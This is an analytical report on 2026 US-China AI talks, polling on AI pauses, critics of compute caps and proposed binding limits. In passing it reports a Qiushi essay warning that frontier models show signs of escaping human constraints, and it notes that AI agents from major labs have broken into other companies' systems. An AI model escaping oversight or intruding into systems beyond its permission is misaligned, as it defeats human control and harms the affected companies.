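Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They did not agree to limit training, share control of chips or inspect each other's data centres. Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

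Talks between China and the United States on AI advanced slowly. Their trade negotiators met in New York on 20 September and "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It would discuss benefits as well as risks (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

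The name is misleading because, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The term now covers translation apps as well as machines smarter than any human. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence in the usual sense would have to define it again.

Trump's position leaves little room for a cap. Asked about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported no specific new developments on AI from the summit. The administration does restrict individual models when it sees a security reason, as it did with Anthropic in June.

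Chinese statements put more stress on control. Xi said publicly that AI must remain "under human control". On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

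The essay is good evidence that senior party circles consider the danger acceptable to discuss, but weaker evidence that China would accept a limit, because a journal article does not bind the government. Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), many said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that tighter American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

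Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange methods for testing dangerous capabilities. He opposes loosening export controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. His approach requires little trust and could give both countries experience they would need for a later treaty. But neither country would know that the other had slowed down, so the approach cannot solve the problem a cap is meant to solve. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough.

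### What the polls measure

Pollsters have asked about AI's speed, its dangers and possible bans, and supporters of limits often cite the answers as if they were interchangeable. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) covers speed. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University survey on fear of extinction. Only the other three surveys in the table included questions about stopping any AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran one soon after the 2023 letter. FLI published another with its 2025 statement, and YouGov ran the third in Britain for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

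| Poll | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, published 8 October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Americans, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 US adults, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
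| FLI | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% for |

The AP-NORC and FLI figures are both 64 per cent only by coincidence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only better labels on chatbots, school rules or slower automation of jobs. FLI's figure is closer to support for a prohibition, but it combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proven safe. FLI and ControlAI also both had an interest in the result.

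None of these questions described a treaty, so respondents did not have to say whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, wait longer for new medicines, or keep to a limit that a rival might be breaking. Majorities might still accept these terms, but the surveys can't show whether they would. The surveys also provide little evidence of how much the issue matters to voters, and someone who supports a ban may still choose a candidate based on food prices.

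Some opposition to AI stems from environmental concerns rather than fear of superintelligence. In another poll that AP-NORC conducted with the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. People with these concerns might support a moratorium on data centres but have no opinion on a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

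Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous. A global cap would need support from governments whose citizens are mostly excited about AI. Excitement in Asia could matter especially because so much of the chip industry is there.

### The opponents

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI causes deaths, because AI could save people from disease, accidents and war. His argument depends on the risk of catastrophe being low, which he mostly assumes. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation.

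Many companies accept rules but prefer standards to pauses. Testers can apply a standard to a model today, whereas a verified halt needs inspection tools that are still prototypes. A standard also targets careless developers and lets careful ones continue, although a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a halt. The preference serves companies' commercial interests, since a company that meets a standard can keep selling its products.

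American security officials object to limits mainly because of China. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance asked what would happen if the US paused and China did not, and feared that Americans could become dependent on Chinese-controlled AI. This is a strong argument against the Sanders bill, which would pause American development immediately and make foreign agreements only a goal of US policy. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their hostility. That precedent supports a joint limit with inspections, which Vance's objection does not rule out, but it does not support the US stopping first.

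Some researchers think the danger of superintelligence is overstated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences, than restrict powerful models to a few organizations. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce and leave everyone exposed once someone gets around them. AI's modest effect on productivity so far fits their account of slow adoption. But a model can cause harm without being widely adopted, and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already broken into other companies' systems.

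Others worry about who would hold the power to stop AI. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that the pause letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected present harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency and accountability. Their worry about concentrated power also applies to caps, but it does not settle whether a cap is needed, because powerful companies and dangerous models can both be problems.

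### From support to binding commitments

| Initiative | Compute limit | Halt | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No FLOP figure | Six months, above GPT-4's level | Open letter |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | None | Ban until two conditions are met | Open letter |
| Data-centre moratorium, 2026 | None, but it restricts hardware | Stops construction, not training | Bill |
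| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | None | None | Political declaration |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23 September 2026 | No figure in the sponsors' summary | Permanent ban and temporary pause | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | No fixed cap, but a power to slow capability growth | The regulator could block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November 2026 | None | None | Proposal |

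The initiatives backed by the most governments make the weakest demands, and no government backs those that would stop development. Leaders can sign a call for human control without deciding which training run is too large, who would inspect it or what would happen to a company that carried it out. The signatories' interests differ on those questions. A country with no frontier developer loses little by supporting a cap, while the US would give up a lead.

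As of early December 2026, no state had accepted a binding ceiling on training compute. The EU's compute threshold only adds duties for developers that cross it, and companies can change their own commitments. The US and China, which together have nearly all of the world's AI compute, had agreed to tell each other about incidents.
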